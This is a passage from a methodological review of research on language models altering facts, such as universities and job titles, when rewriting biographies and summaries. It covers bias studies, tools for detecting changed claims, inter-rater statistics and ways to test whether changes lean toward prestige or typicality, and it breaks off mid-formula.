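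*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (2025) cites a similar result from Kaplan and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5 used more agentic terms in letters for men. Of the 16 studies of gender bias in that review, 15 found some. Studies that find a bias may be easier to publish, so this share is weak evidence of how common bias is. Wan and colleagues report the statistical significance of the gaps but not their size in percentage points, and with thousands of letters even a small gap can be highly significant.

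The team also tested whether the content that models invent is more biased than the content they are given. A program checked each sentence of a letter against the whole biography and marked it as invented if the biography didn't support it. The team then compared the invented sentences with the full letters, testing whether they were more formal, positive or agentic in letters for men and less so in letters for women.

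Six of the 12 tests were significant, and the paper concludes that the models amplify gender bias when they invent things. The other six tests tell a different story. Their p-values were all 0.99 or 1.00, and in a one-sided test a value that close to 1 means that the difference ran the opposite way. Read like this, the 12 results are:

| Invented sentences, compared with the full letter | Men's letters | Women's letters |
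|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, formality | higher | higher |
| ChatGPT, positivity | higher | higher |
| ChatGPT, agency | lower | lower |
| Alpaca, formality | lower | lower |
| Alpaca, positivity | higher | higher |
| Alpaca, agency | lower | lower |

In every row, invented content shifted men's and women's letters in the same direction. ChatGPT's invented sentences, for example, were more positive and less agentic than the rest for both genders. Invention could still widen the gap if it shifted one gender's letters further, but the paper doesn't report how large the shifts were, so the tests don't establish that invented content is more biased than supplied content.

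"Invented" also covers sentences such as "she is a joy to work with", which has no basis in a Wikipedia biography, but a reference letter needs praise of that sort. The study shows that the two old models praised men and women differently, not that they got more facts wrong about one gender than the other.

### Care notes with only the gender changed

Summaries leave less room for praise, and the best evidence on them comes from social care. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real notes on the needs of 617 older people in London. Llama 3 wrote a gender-swapped version of each note. A program compared the sentence counts and words in each pair, and Rickman excluded pairs that did not match, as well as notes that would not make sense after a swap, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy.

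Two open models from 2024, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma (7 billion), and two models from 2019 summarised both versions at six length limits. Each pair of notes contained the same health terms, so any difference in the summaries had to come from the model or from chance.

| Terms in the summaries | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men | Gemma, women | Gemma, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
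| Physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 | 3,351 | 3,623 |

Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. It also described men more directly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

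Summaries about women more often opened by describing the document instead of the person. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, mostly in phrases such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". In a summary with a length limit, such an opening leaves less room for her diagnoses.

The differences came mainly from omission. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that were missing from the original notes and found only 18 invented diagnoses across all four models, 11 for women and seven for men. In the terms used for biographies, Gemma replaced some specific facts with vague ones and left others out, but did not swap one diagnosis for another.

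Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. This could do harm in care notes, because councils allocate care by need, and a woman who seems to be coping may get less of it. The same tone in a biography might only be flattering. A prestige score would miss this problem, because whether a change is favourable depends on what the reader will use the text for.

The result for Llama 3 may not hold for other tasks. Rickman mentions other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. Llama 3 had also tidied the notes before it summarised them, which could have helped it slightly, although the tidied notes were almost identical to the originals. The notes were 200 to 500 words long, which is close to the length of many biographies but far shorter than a full care record.

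### Life stories by race and gender

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) examines summaries of interviews in which 154 Black and white Americans described their lives as the chapters of a book. The interviews averaged about 3,500 words. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B) wrote the summaries, because privacy rules prevented the use of commercial services for the interviews.

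The Black men and the white women in the study had told different stories, so their interviews were not counterfactual pairs, and a difference between their summaries could be accurate. The researchers therefore measured how far each summary departed from its own interview, and they compared summaries made with and without a sentence that stated the speaker's race and gender.

On the first measure, all three models kept a similar amount of the original wording for each group, but they preserved the meaning of the interviews less evenly. Qwen preserved it least in its summaries of Black men. Llama 3.2 3B preserved it better for white men than for Black men and women, and Llama 3.1 8B preserved it better for white men than for white women.

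In their summaries, all three models also made Black men sound warmer than they had in their own words, while the largest increases in apparent competence were for white men. The reference letters showed a similar pattern, except that they portrayed women as warm.

Stating the speaker's race and gender in the prompt changed which personal values the models found in the same interview. With Llama 3.1 8B, "hard work" became more common for white men and less common for white women. With Llama 3.2 3B, "perseverance" became less common for Black women. Only one change appeared in all three models, which were less likely to list self-awareness or personal growth when the prompt described the speaker as a Black man. This test gives cleaner evidence of bias than the comparisons between groups because the interview stays the same.

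Some individual changes were serious. One man described early success at school, then a slide into addiction, which he connected with his family. The summary left out the success and presented his whole life as revolving around addiction. A similar change in a biography would greatly lower the person's status without adding a false credential. Another summary turned a Black speaker's account of having had few good experiences with white people into "hatred for white people".

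Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people, and gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women. With all three models, they rated women as coming across as more competent than men. This may not contradict the software's results, because the software measured the change between interview and summary. The students judged the summary alone, so with only two people from each group, their ratings may reflect that the women had more to be proud of. Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the statistically significant shifts as small, and say that some models may still be good enough for practical use.

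### Professions nobody has compared

The *Nature* experiment covered 54 occupations but gives little evidence of how the distortions differ between them. Its list favours science, technology and the arts. It includes a harpist, a number theorist and an astronaut, but no lawyer, electrician or farm worker. The paper reports the résumé gaps only as averages over all the occupations, so it doesn't show whether female engineers lost more experience than female nurses. It does report that the age gap in Google's pictures was wider for higher-status jobs, but the correlation was very weak (0.08), and the pictures didn't come from a chatbot.

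The audit of 41 occupations includes manual work such as truck driving and construction, but only jobs with at least 50,000 workers. Its analysis covers who appears in each job and what they earn, but not the biographies that came with the personas. Those biographies could show whether models give a female lawyer a less prestigious law school than a male one.

None of the studies that started from a source text compared professions. Takano's ten résumés are weak evidence that models alter mixed careers more than conventional ones, but the names were removed, so they can't show whether this depends on gender or race. Law, medicine and academia would be good professions to study first, because a university's name matters a lot in all three. Nobody appears to have had a model rewrite biographies from these professions that differ only in the person's gender or race.

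## How to find and classify the changed facts

To count how often a chatbot changes a university or a job title, a researcher has to compare each rewrite with its source text, claim by claim. A person can do this by hand for a few dozen texts. Existing tools can automate parts of the comparison for thousands of texts, but no published tool appears to do all of it for biographies.

### The procedure on a short biography

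Take an invented source text:

> Ruth Hallam has a chemistry degree from UMass Lowell and a master's from Salem State. She taught at a school in Fall River for six years. She is now deputy manager of a water-testing laboratory and was runner-up for a city staff award in 2021.

And a rewrite:

> Ruth Hallam holds a chemistry degree from the University of Massachusetts and a master's from Boston University. After several years as a teacher, she now manages a water-testing laboratory, where she leads a team of scientists.

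1. Split both texts into atomic claims. "A chemistry degree from UMass Lowell" contains two, because the university could change while the subject stays the same. The source text has ten claims and the rewrite has nine.
2. Align the claims about the same attribute, such as the university that awarded the master's. Pair degrees by level and subject, not by their order in the text. Otherwise a rewrite that mentions the master's first will seem to have changed both universities.
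3. Resolve name variants, so that "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" count as one place. Some variants need context, since "PSU" can mean Portland State or Penn State.
4. Label each pair as kept, substituted or made vaguer (still true, but less specific). A source claim with no partner is omitted, and a rewrite claim with no partner is added.
5. Send doubtful pairs to a human, along with both full texts.

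| Attribute | Source text | Rewrite | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of first degree | chemistry | chemistry | kept |
| University of first degree | UMass Lowell | University of Massachusetts | made vaguer (human decision) |
| Level of second degree | master's | master's | kept |
| University of second degree | Salem State | Boston University | substituted |
| Earlier job | taught at a school | teacher | kept |
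| Place of earlier job | Fall River | none | omitted |
| Length of earlier job | six years | several years | made vaguer |
| Current workplace | water-testing laboratory | water-testing laboratory | kept |
| Current post | deputy manager | manager | substituted (human decision) |
| Award | runner-up, 2021 | none | omitted |
| Team | none | leads a team of scientists | added |

Lowell is a campus of the University of Massachusetts, so the rewrite is accurate, but many readers will think of the better-known campus at Amherst. A study of prestige should count such cases separately. The change to her current post is harder to classify because a deputy manager does manage things, but most readers would take "manages a laboratory" to mean that she runs it. A researcher could reasonably decide either case the other way, but it is more important to record the decision and apply it to every text.

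Splitting a text into claims also involves judgement. Min, Krishna and colleagues (*FActScore*, 2023) had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, split biographies into claims and had people correct the result. The people divided the model's claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The number of changed universities per 100 universities in the source texts is therefore a steadier measure than a percentage of all claims.

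### Precision, recall and F1

A tool that looks for changes can raise false alarms or miss real changes. Two numbers measure this:

precision = real changes flagged / everything flagged

recall = real changes flagged / all real changes

F1 combines them, and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a chatbot has changed 20 of 1,000 universities, and a tool flags 25, of which 15 are real changes. The tool's precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.67. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide here because a tool that never flags anything would be 98% accurate.

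### Matching names

The simplest tool is a program that checks whether each name in the source text also appears in the rewrite. It would detect that Salem State is missing, but it would also flag every abbreviation that isn't on its list of variants. It would miss the lost "deputy", the invented team, and any rewrite that keeps both universities but swaps their degrees. There seems to be no published accuracy figure for name matching on rewritten biographies.

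In the fluent-memory study, shubhamg planned to score the answers automatically by treating the first character named in each as the model's answer, but this rule produced about ten false findings. It marked five correct answers about the film *Django Unchained* as wrong because "Django" is in the title. When models mentioned the Lexow Committee, which is named after an investigator, the rule counted this as naming him as the criminal. On some history questions, models repeated a false name to correct it, and the rule counted this as agreement. These mistakes were easy to believe because they all supported the hypothesis shubhamg hoped to confirm.

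The same rule made the opposite mistake with a later model, Claude Sonnet 5. The model wrongly corrected the user 13 times, giving Jerry's part in the *Seinfeld* scene to Elaine or Kramer. The rule checked only for Jerry and George, so it scored 12 of these errors as correct because the answers also mentioned Jerry, as in "it's actually Elaine, not Jerry".

shubhamg replaced the rule with reading and finished with a second reading of about 900 responses. That second reading still changed the results, moving one error rate from 70% to 63% and another from 43% to 47%. It also turned up three kinds of failure in which the model rejects a true statement without naming anyone wrong. No name rule could have found those.

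A search of biographies for "Harvard", "Stanford" and "MIT" would count "turned down a place at Stanford" as a Stanford degree, and it would miss a change from Stanford to Fresno State. The second problem is worse, because searching only for famous names can find upgrades but not downgrades. The results would lean toward prestige even if the chatbot's errors didn't.

### A gate for required facts

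Matching works better when the researcher wrote the facts and knows which ones must be preserved. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates in 17 occupations and produced five versions of each résumé, all meant to state the same qualifications: the original in bullet points, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with simulated layout errors.

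A program with fixed rules then checked each version. It rejected any résumé that lacked a required fact, included a skill from the job's list without support, or revealed how well qualified the candidate was meant to be. It accepted 505 of the 510 versions.

The 1% failure rate mainly measures how much material Chen and Xiao had to throw away, not how often chatbots change facts in ordinary rewrites. The 510 résumés include the 102 originals, and only the polished versions resemble what users get when they ask a chatbot to improve a résumé. The paper doesn't say which five failed. If all five were polished versions, the failure rate for those would be 4.9%. The polishing instructions also ruled out adding new skills, which most users don't do. And the gate checks only the facts and skills on its lists, so a résumé with an invented prize could pass.

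### Testing whether one sentence follows from another

An entailment model takes two passages and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. To test faithfulness, researchers give it the source text and a sentence from the output. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested 1,800 clinical-trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this way, and counted a sentence as faithful if the probability was above 0.5. *PrefixNLI* (2025) used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a fact-checking model that gives a yes or no for each sentence.

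Whole sentences are too coarse for biographies. The first sentence of the Hallam rewrite contains three acceptable claims and one false one, and a single verdict can't show which is which. After splitting and aligning the claims, a researcher can run the test in both directions and read off a label:

| Rewrite's claim follows from the source's | Source's claim follows from the rewrite's | Label |
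|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | kept |
| yes | no | made vaguer |
| no | yes | made more specific |
| no | no | substituted |

"Six years" implies "several years" but not the reverse, so the rewrite is vaguer. You have to match each claim with its original before classifying the change. A master's from Boston University doesn't contradict a master's from Salem State, because a person can have both, so you can't tell that one replaced the other until you have matched the two claims.

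Entailment models can recognise paraphrases that name matching misses. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), they detect inconsistencies better than measures that count shared words, though early versions trained on general examples did poorly on summaries. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) notes that they are less accurate on unfamiliar subjects. Nobody appears to have measured their accuracy on substituted credentials, so anyone using one would have to test it first.

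### FActScore

FActScore is the share of a text's claims that a chosen reference supports:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims.

Min and colleagues developed it for biographies written without a source text. They took 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked three systems of the time for a biography of each, and paid fact-checkers to compare every claim with Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%.

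For a rewrite, the source text can replace Wikipedia as the reference. The source supports six of the nine claims about Hallam, so the rewrite scores 67%. The score gives the invented team the same weight as the changed university. It also doesn't count omissions, so a rewrite that said only "Ruth Hallam has a master's degree" would score 100%.

Checking by hand cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version and reported an error below 2%. That error is the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, where wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. It also depends on choosing the better of two checkers for each system. Anyone who wants to know which university changed needs the accuracy on individual claims. ChatGPT with passages from Wikipedia had an F1 of 0.88 for finding InstructGPT's unsupported claims, 0.80 for ChatGPT's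 and 0.66 for Perplexity's.

The checker should do better on rewrites. In a sample of 30 of its mistakes, 70% happened because the search didn't fetch a passage with the evidence. A source text of a few hundred words fits entirely in the prompt, so no search is needed. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, similarly put a person's entire Wikipedia article in the prompt when they used GPT-5.4 to label claims in biographies.

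Three of the automatic checkers also accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, though Wikipedia describes him as Canadian. Min and colleagues attribute the error to an association between names and nationalities. If the model that rewrites a text and the model that checks it have learned the same associations, the checker may miss the errors that make a person more typical.

The choice of checker also changes the score a lot. GPT-4's biographies scored 73% and 60% with the two original set-ups. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used open models to check the same biographies and got 50%. The ranking of ten writing models hardly changed, so FActScores are useful for comparing models scored by the same checker, but not for comparing results from different studies.

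### LLM judges

An LLM judge can read both texts and list and label each change. It can handle paraphrases, abbreviations and job titles in one step, which makes it the most flexible of the four tools. Its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task.

The best reported result comes from MonperrusBench. Monperrus gave five judges the biographies that models had written about him and a list of the false claims he had already found, then asked which of those claims each biography contained.

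| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The F1 of 0.93 measures how well the judge recognises known errors. Monperrus had already done the harder work of finding them, and he points out that a judge working from his list can't detect a new falsehood. GPT-5.2 found as large a share of the errors as Gemini 3 Pro, but about a third of the statements it flagged were not errors. The sample is also small, since Gemini's precision and recall correspond to finding 77 of 88 errors with one false alarm.

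*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a task closer to checking a rewrite. The models compared summaries with the original news articles and looked for unsupported content, without a list of known errors. Their verdicts matched the existing human labels 86–89% of the time. But only 18% of the summaries in the larger dataset contained an error, so a judge that always answered "no error" would have scored 82% there. The prompt also asked only for the first unsupported passage, so the judges did not have to find every change.

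Some of the models' apparent mistakes were probably errors in the human labels. Two people reviewed 141 cases in which the two models and the original label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one dataset and 87% in the other. But the reviewers could see the models' explanations as they decided, and a fluent explanation may have swayed them.

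A judge can also mark a text by what it learned in training instead of by the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to general-knowledge questions with wrong ones and told judges to mark by the reference. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 percentage points, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the altered reference. A firmer instruction reduced the drop but did not eliminate it. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 3 points.

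*Task Matters* (2025) found the same weakness in GPT-4o and suggests, based on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in other tasks, that stronger models might be worse. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering. The risk is probably lower for private people, because a judge is unlikely to have memorised which universities they attended.

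A large study can reasonably start by matching names, which takes little computation and gives results that are easy to trace, and then have a recent LLM judge read every pair of texts. The judge should come from a different company than the model that wrote the rewrites. People then decide the cases where the two methods disagree.

### Checking the labels by hand

Whichever tools a study uses, people need to label a sample of claims to find out how often the tools are wrong. The sample has to include claims that the tools marked as unchanged, because any changes the tools missed will be among them.

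Suppose a tool checks 10,000 claims and flags 100 as substituted. People examine all 100 and confirm 80, so the precision is 80%. They also examine 500 of the 9,900 unflagged claims and find two substitutions. At that rate, the tool would have missed about 40 substitutions, so the true number is about 120 and recall is 80 / 120, or 67%. Because the estimate of missed substitutions is based on only two cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5 to 140, and recall could be anywhere from 36% to 94%. A larger sample of unflagged claims would narrow this range more than further work on the flagged ones.

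Two people should label the sample separately, without seeing the tool's verdict or any ranking of the universities. It also helps to hide which text is the source, so that a labeller who expects upgrades can't favour them, even unintentionally. The researcher can show each pair in random order as text A and text B, then have a program convert the answers to "added" and "omitted".

The report should give the raters' agreement as it stood before they discussed their differences. Raw agreement is too generous when changes are rare. Say that two raters label 1,000 pairs and each marks ten as substituted, but only five of those are the same pairs. They agree on 990 of the 1,000 and yet on only a third of the 15 pairs that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

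κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here the observed agreement is 0.99 and the chance agreement is 0.9802, so κ is about 0.49. Kappa is useless when a rater gives every item the same label, so Renze reported only raw agreement on whether scenes were verified. Publishing the full table of both raters' labels is best because readers can then calculate either figure.

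Disagreements also show where the instructions are unclear. In the FActScore study, pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 88–96% of claims, depending on which system had written the biography. Of the disagreements examined, only 21% were slips, while about 70% were debatable, such as whether a man who had produced one music video "was a producer". Biographies raise many similar questions, such as whether "studied at" means the same as "graduated from", and the coding rules should settle them before the main count begins.

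Finally, the researcher should calculate precision and recall separately for changes to more prestigious names and changes to less prestigious ones. If a tool finds 90% of the upgrades but only 60% of the downgrades, a chatbot that makes equal numbers of each will appear to make 50% more upgrades than downgrades. Later tests of direction can correct for this only if someone has measured the difference in recall.

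## How to test whether the changes lean toward prestige

After listing the changed facts, a researcher has to decide how prestigious each one is and what the errors would look like if the chatbot had no preference. The second decision is easier to get wrong, because a chatbot that picks replacement universities at random can still produce far more upgrades than downgrades.

### Four measures

Suppose a chatbot rewrites 2,000 biographies that each name one university, and it changes the university in 40 of them. The new university ranks higher than the original in 30 cases, lower in six and the same in four.

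The substitution rate shows how often facts change at all:

substitution rate = substituted facts / facts of that kind in the source texts.

The rate here is 40 / 2,000, or 2%. Each university in a source text counts once, so the rate can't exceed 100%, unlike the elite-university score for invented technology workers, which did.

The mean prestige shift averages the shifts of the individual substitutions. If *k* facts changed and *s* is the status score,

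mean prestige shift = (1/*k*) × Σ [*s*(new fact) − *s*(old fact)].

If the 30 upgrades average +25 points and the six downgrades average −20, the mean is (30 × 25 − 6 × 20) / 40, or about +16 points. Averaged over all 2,000 biographies, the mean is only +0.3 points. A study should report both figures, because a strong lean in rare errors hardly affects the average user.

A few huge jumps can dominate a mean. The share of upward changes avoids this by ignoring the size of each shift:

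share of upward changes = upgrades / (upgrades + downgrades).

That gives 30 / 36, or 83%, with the four ties left out.

The last measure needs *t*, the share of biographies of similar people that contain a fact:

change in typicality = (1/*k*) × Σ log₂ [*t*(new fact) / *t*(old fact)].

The logarithm makes each doubling in frequency add 1. If a chatbot replaces a university that appears in 1 of 1,000 similar biographies with one that appears in 8 of 1,000, the frequency doubles three times, so the change is +3.

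### How the choice of ranking can create a result

World university rankings differ considerably. Moed (2016), in *A critical comparative analysis of five world university rankings*, found 194 different universities across the five top-100 lists, only 35 of which were in every list. The Shanghai ranking covers an unusually large number of American universities, while QS and Times Higher Education cover unusually many British and Australian ones. If a chatbot changed people's universities from American to British ones, the change might therefore look like an upgrade on one ranking and a downgrade on another.

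A university's rank depends on how the ranking weights measures such as graduation rates and admissions. *How Reliable are University Rankings?* (Dasdan, Van Lare and Zivaljevic, 2020) ranked about 600 American universities on 11 such measures and found that several different universities could come first under reasonable-looking weights. Its own ranking, based on 1995 data, places Harvey Mudd, a small science college in California, 11th and Berkeley 16th. Rankings that reward research output put Berkeley near the top and usually leave Harvey Mudd out. If a chatbot replaces Harvey Mudd with Berkeley, the change could therefore count as a downgrade, an upgrade or a missing value, depending on the ranking.

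Rankings omit even some prominent universities, so the analysis needs a rule for missing values. Moed could not find Rockefeller University, 33rd in the Shanghai ranking, in the Times Higher Education list. Dropping unranked universities removes the obscure ones, which a model may be most likely to change. Giving them all the lowest score counts every change from an unranked university to a ranked one as an upgrade. Both rules can bias the result, so the analysis is worth running both ways. Rankings also differ in whether they list a state university's campuses separately. Moed gives the University of Massachusetts as an example, so the change from "UMass Lowell" to "University of Massachusetts" in Ruth Hallam's biography could score zero or a large gain, depending on the ranking.

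For academics, hiring records offer a better scale. Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, treat a university as prestigious if other prestigious universities hire its graduates. This separates prestige from the number of professors a university trains, which is closer to typicality. They also ranked universities separately in 107 fields. Rankings often agree across fields, but the one for pathology had an average correlation of only 0.2 with the others, so testing a pathologist's biography requires the pathology ranking. The rankings cover only the United States, and they measure standing among academics, which may differ from what a law firm or the public thinks.

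Other kinds of fact need other scales:

- **Job titles.** *The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway* uses a scale from 1 to 100 that comes from international surveys about the prestige of occupations. The scale scores occupations, not seniority, so a change from "deputy manager" to "manager" would probably count as no change.
- **Employers.** Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility*, score an employer's prestige separately from its number of staff. People who moved into jobs that allowed remote work more often rose in seniority but also tended to join less prestigious employers. A chatbot's change could likewise be an upgrade in one respect and a downgrade in another, so titles and employers need separate scores.
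- **Awards.** *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) measures the prestige of 2,460 scientific prizes by the monthly views of their Wikipedia pages. Page views also measure familiarity, so this scale can't show whether a chatbot favours prestigious prizes or just well-known ones.

The researcher should choose the main ranking before seeing any results, then repeat the analysis with a second one, because even similar rankings differ. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) compared a ranking based on professors' later moves with one based on their first jobs. The correlation was 0.75, and about a quarter of the top tenth in the later-moves ranking was outside the top tenth in the first-jobs ranking.

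### Why 30 upgrades out of 36 may mean nothing

If upgrades and downgrades were equally likely, the chance of at least 30 upgrades among 36 changes would be about 1 in 29,000. Even a probability this small may not be decisive, because the assumption that half the changes would be upgrades is often wrong.

If every university in the source texts comes from the bottom fifth of the ranking, at least four-fifths of all universities rank higher. A chatbot that picks replacements at random will therefore choose a higher-ranked university at least 80% of the time on average, or about 29 times in 36. Even at exactly 80%, about 40% of such experiments would produce 30 or more upgrades.

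The true expectation is even higher, because most universities in the bottom fifth also rank below others in that fifth. If the source universities are spread evenly across the bottom fifth, a random replacement will be more prestigious 90% of the time, or about 32 times in 36. The chatbot's 30 upgrades would then be slightly fewer than chance predicts. The mean prestige shift has the same problem, because these sources average the 10th percentile and random replacements average the 50th. The expected shift is therefore +40 percentile points without any bias.

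Real career moves show a milder version. Yan and Ni studied 12,207 moves by American professors between 2011 and 2020 and divided the universities into five tiers of prestige. Of all moves, 35.2% were to a higher tier and 20.0% to a lower one, so 64% of the moves that changed tier were upward. But prestigious universities also hire many people. When Yan and Ni shuffled the moves at random but kept each university's total arrivals and departures, upward moves still exceeded downward ones by 11.1 percentage points, against 15.2 in the real data. About 59% of the moves between tiers in the shuffled data were upward, so comparing the real 64% with 50% would have greatly overstated the effect of prestige.

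Studies of chatbots' errors can fall into the same trap. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, to name film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players from memory. Depending on the topic, about 40–70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right ones, measured by the number of languages in which Wikipedia has a page about them. The medians changed in different directions:

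| Question | Median popularity of the true answer | Median popularity of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 21 | 5 |
| Who performed this song? | 31.5 | 39 |
| Where was this player born? | 75 | 186 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular, but for films the typical wrong answer was less popular. They don't compare the errors with directors or cities drawn at random, so the percentages can't show whether the model leans toward popular names. The wrong birthplaces do suggest a pull toward the typical, because the model kept giving the same cities, and only 13% of these answers were distinct.

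### Balanced sources and simulated errors

One remedy is to use equal numbers of source texts from every part of the ranking. If the chatbot is equally likely to change any university, and equally likely to replace it with any other, every possible upgrade has a matching downgrade, so the expected share of upward changes is 50%.

Sampling equally from each fifth of the ranking doesn't make errors equally common in each fifth, though. In this invented example, a chatbot rewrites 200 biographies from each fifth. It changes obscure universities more often than famous ones, as research on rare facts suggests it might, but picks every replacement at random.

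| Fifth of the ranking | Source texts | Substitutions | Expected upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 200 | 20 | 18.0 |
| Second | 200 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 200 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Fourth | 200 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Top | 200 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 36 | 26.4 |

Random replacement now produces upgrades 73% of the time, even though the sources are balanced. At that rate, 30 or more of 36 changes would be upgrades by chance about 8% of the time, so 30 upgrades would be weak evidence that the changes lean toward prestige.

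A simulation handles this better because it starts from the universities that actually changed:

1. List the true university for each substitution.
2. For each one, draw a replacement at random from a pool chosen in advance, such as all universities in the same country that teach the subject.
3. Calculate the share of upward changes.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the simulated share is at least as high as the real one.

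The meaning of "undirected" depends on which universities are in the pool and how likely the simulation is to pick each one. A study should run the simulation both with equal chances and with chances proportional to each university's typicality. The first version tests whether the lean goes beyond what the sources' ranks explain, and the second tests whether it goes beyond a simple preference for common names.

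Neither version covers misreading, such as mistaking a professor's doctoral university for their current employer. Professors usually work at a less prestigious university than the one that trained them, and the typical professor has moved down by 18% of the prestige hierarchy, according to Wapman and colleagues. This mistake therefore usually makes the employer look more prestigious than it is, while the reverse mistake usually makes the doctoral university look less prestigious. A third simulation could swap names within the same biography to show how much of the lean such mix-ups would cause.

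*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' citations with simulated random choices. Eleven models received abstracts of real papers and wrote short reviews that cited at most ten of the 30 papers shown. The team had replaced the authors' names and hidden the journals and citation counts, so the models had few clues to prestige. The 12 most-cited of the 120 papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of each model's citations. Chance alone would give the top 12 more than a tenth of the citations, because some papers always come out ahead by luck. When the team redrew every choice at random from the same 30 papers, the top 12 received 15.6%. The models all exceeded this, so they shared a preference for certain papers that the usual signs of status can't explain.

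Another test is to compare models with people. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), models recommended references with median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 for the fields. This gap exaggerates the models' bias, because human authors also cite famous papers more often than obscure ones. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing citations from published papers and having models fill the gaps. The models still chose more popular papers than the human authors had. A similar test for biographies would have human editors rewrite some of the same source texts. The editors should rarely change a university, but their rewrites would show how many of the vaguer and more flattering phrases are normal editing.

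### Separating prestige from typicality

Even strong evidence of a lean toward prestigious universities could reflect a lean toward common ones instead. To separate the two, the source texts need to include four kinds of university: prestigious and common, prestigious and rare, ordinary and common, and ordinary and rare. The examples below are for biographies of software engineers in California. A real study would need to check them against counts from actual biographies, because a university's size doesn't always match how often it appears in text.

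| The source text names | If the chatbot favours prestige | If the chatbot favours typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford (prestigious, common) | few changes | few changes |
| Harvey Mudd (prestigious, rare) | few changes | changes to common names, including ordinary ones |
| San José State (ordinary, common) | changes to prestigious names, including rare ones | few changes |
| Framingham State (ordinary, rare) | changes to prestigious names | changes to common names |

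To separate the two explanations, we can compare how often the chatbot changes Harvey Mudd to San José State with how often it does the reverse. More changes to San José State would favor typicality, and more changes to Harvey Mudd would favor prestige. A change from Framingham State to Stanford fits both explanations, so such changes alone can't show which is better.

*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* used such a design to separate prestige from country. Four small models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, scored applicants from 0 to 10. The first experiment compared MIT with three Latin American universities, so prestige and country changed together. The second compared a high-prestige and a low-prestige university in the United States (MIT and Framingham State) and in Latin America (the National Autonomous University of Mexico and the University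 of Guayaquil in Ecuador). High prestige added 0.185 points to the score, and a location in the United States added 0.126.

UNAM, which is prestigious but Mexican, scored 0.058 points higher than Framingham State, which is American but not prestigious (95% confidence interval −0.072 to +0.186). Apart from rounding, this difference is the prestige effect minus the country effect. Because the interval includes zero, the experiment did not establish which effect was larger, though it found evidence for both. A test of prestige against typicality could easily end the same way, because showing that one effect is larger than the other usually takes more data than showing that either exists. The experiment also had only one university of each kind, so something peculiar to MIT or Guayaquil could have affected the result. A study of biographies should use many of each.

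A statistical model can use all the substitutions instead of just the decisive pairs. Suppose the chance that the chatbot picks university *j* as a replacement is proportional to

*t_j*^*b* × exp(*a* × *s_j*),

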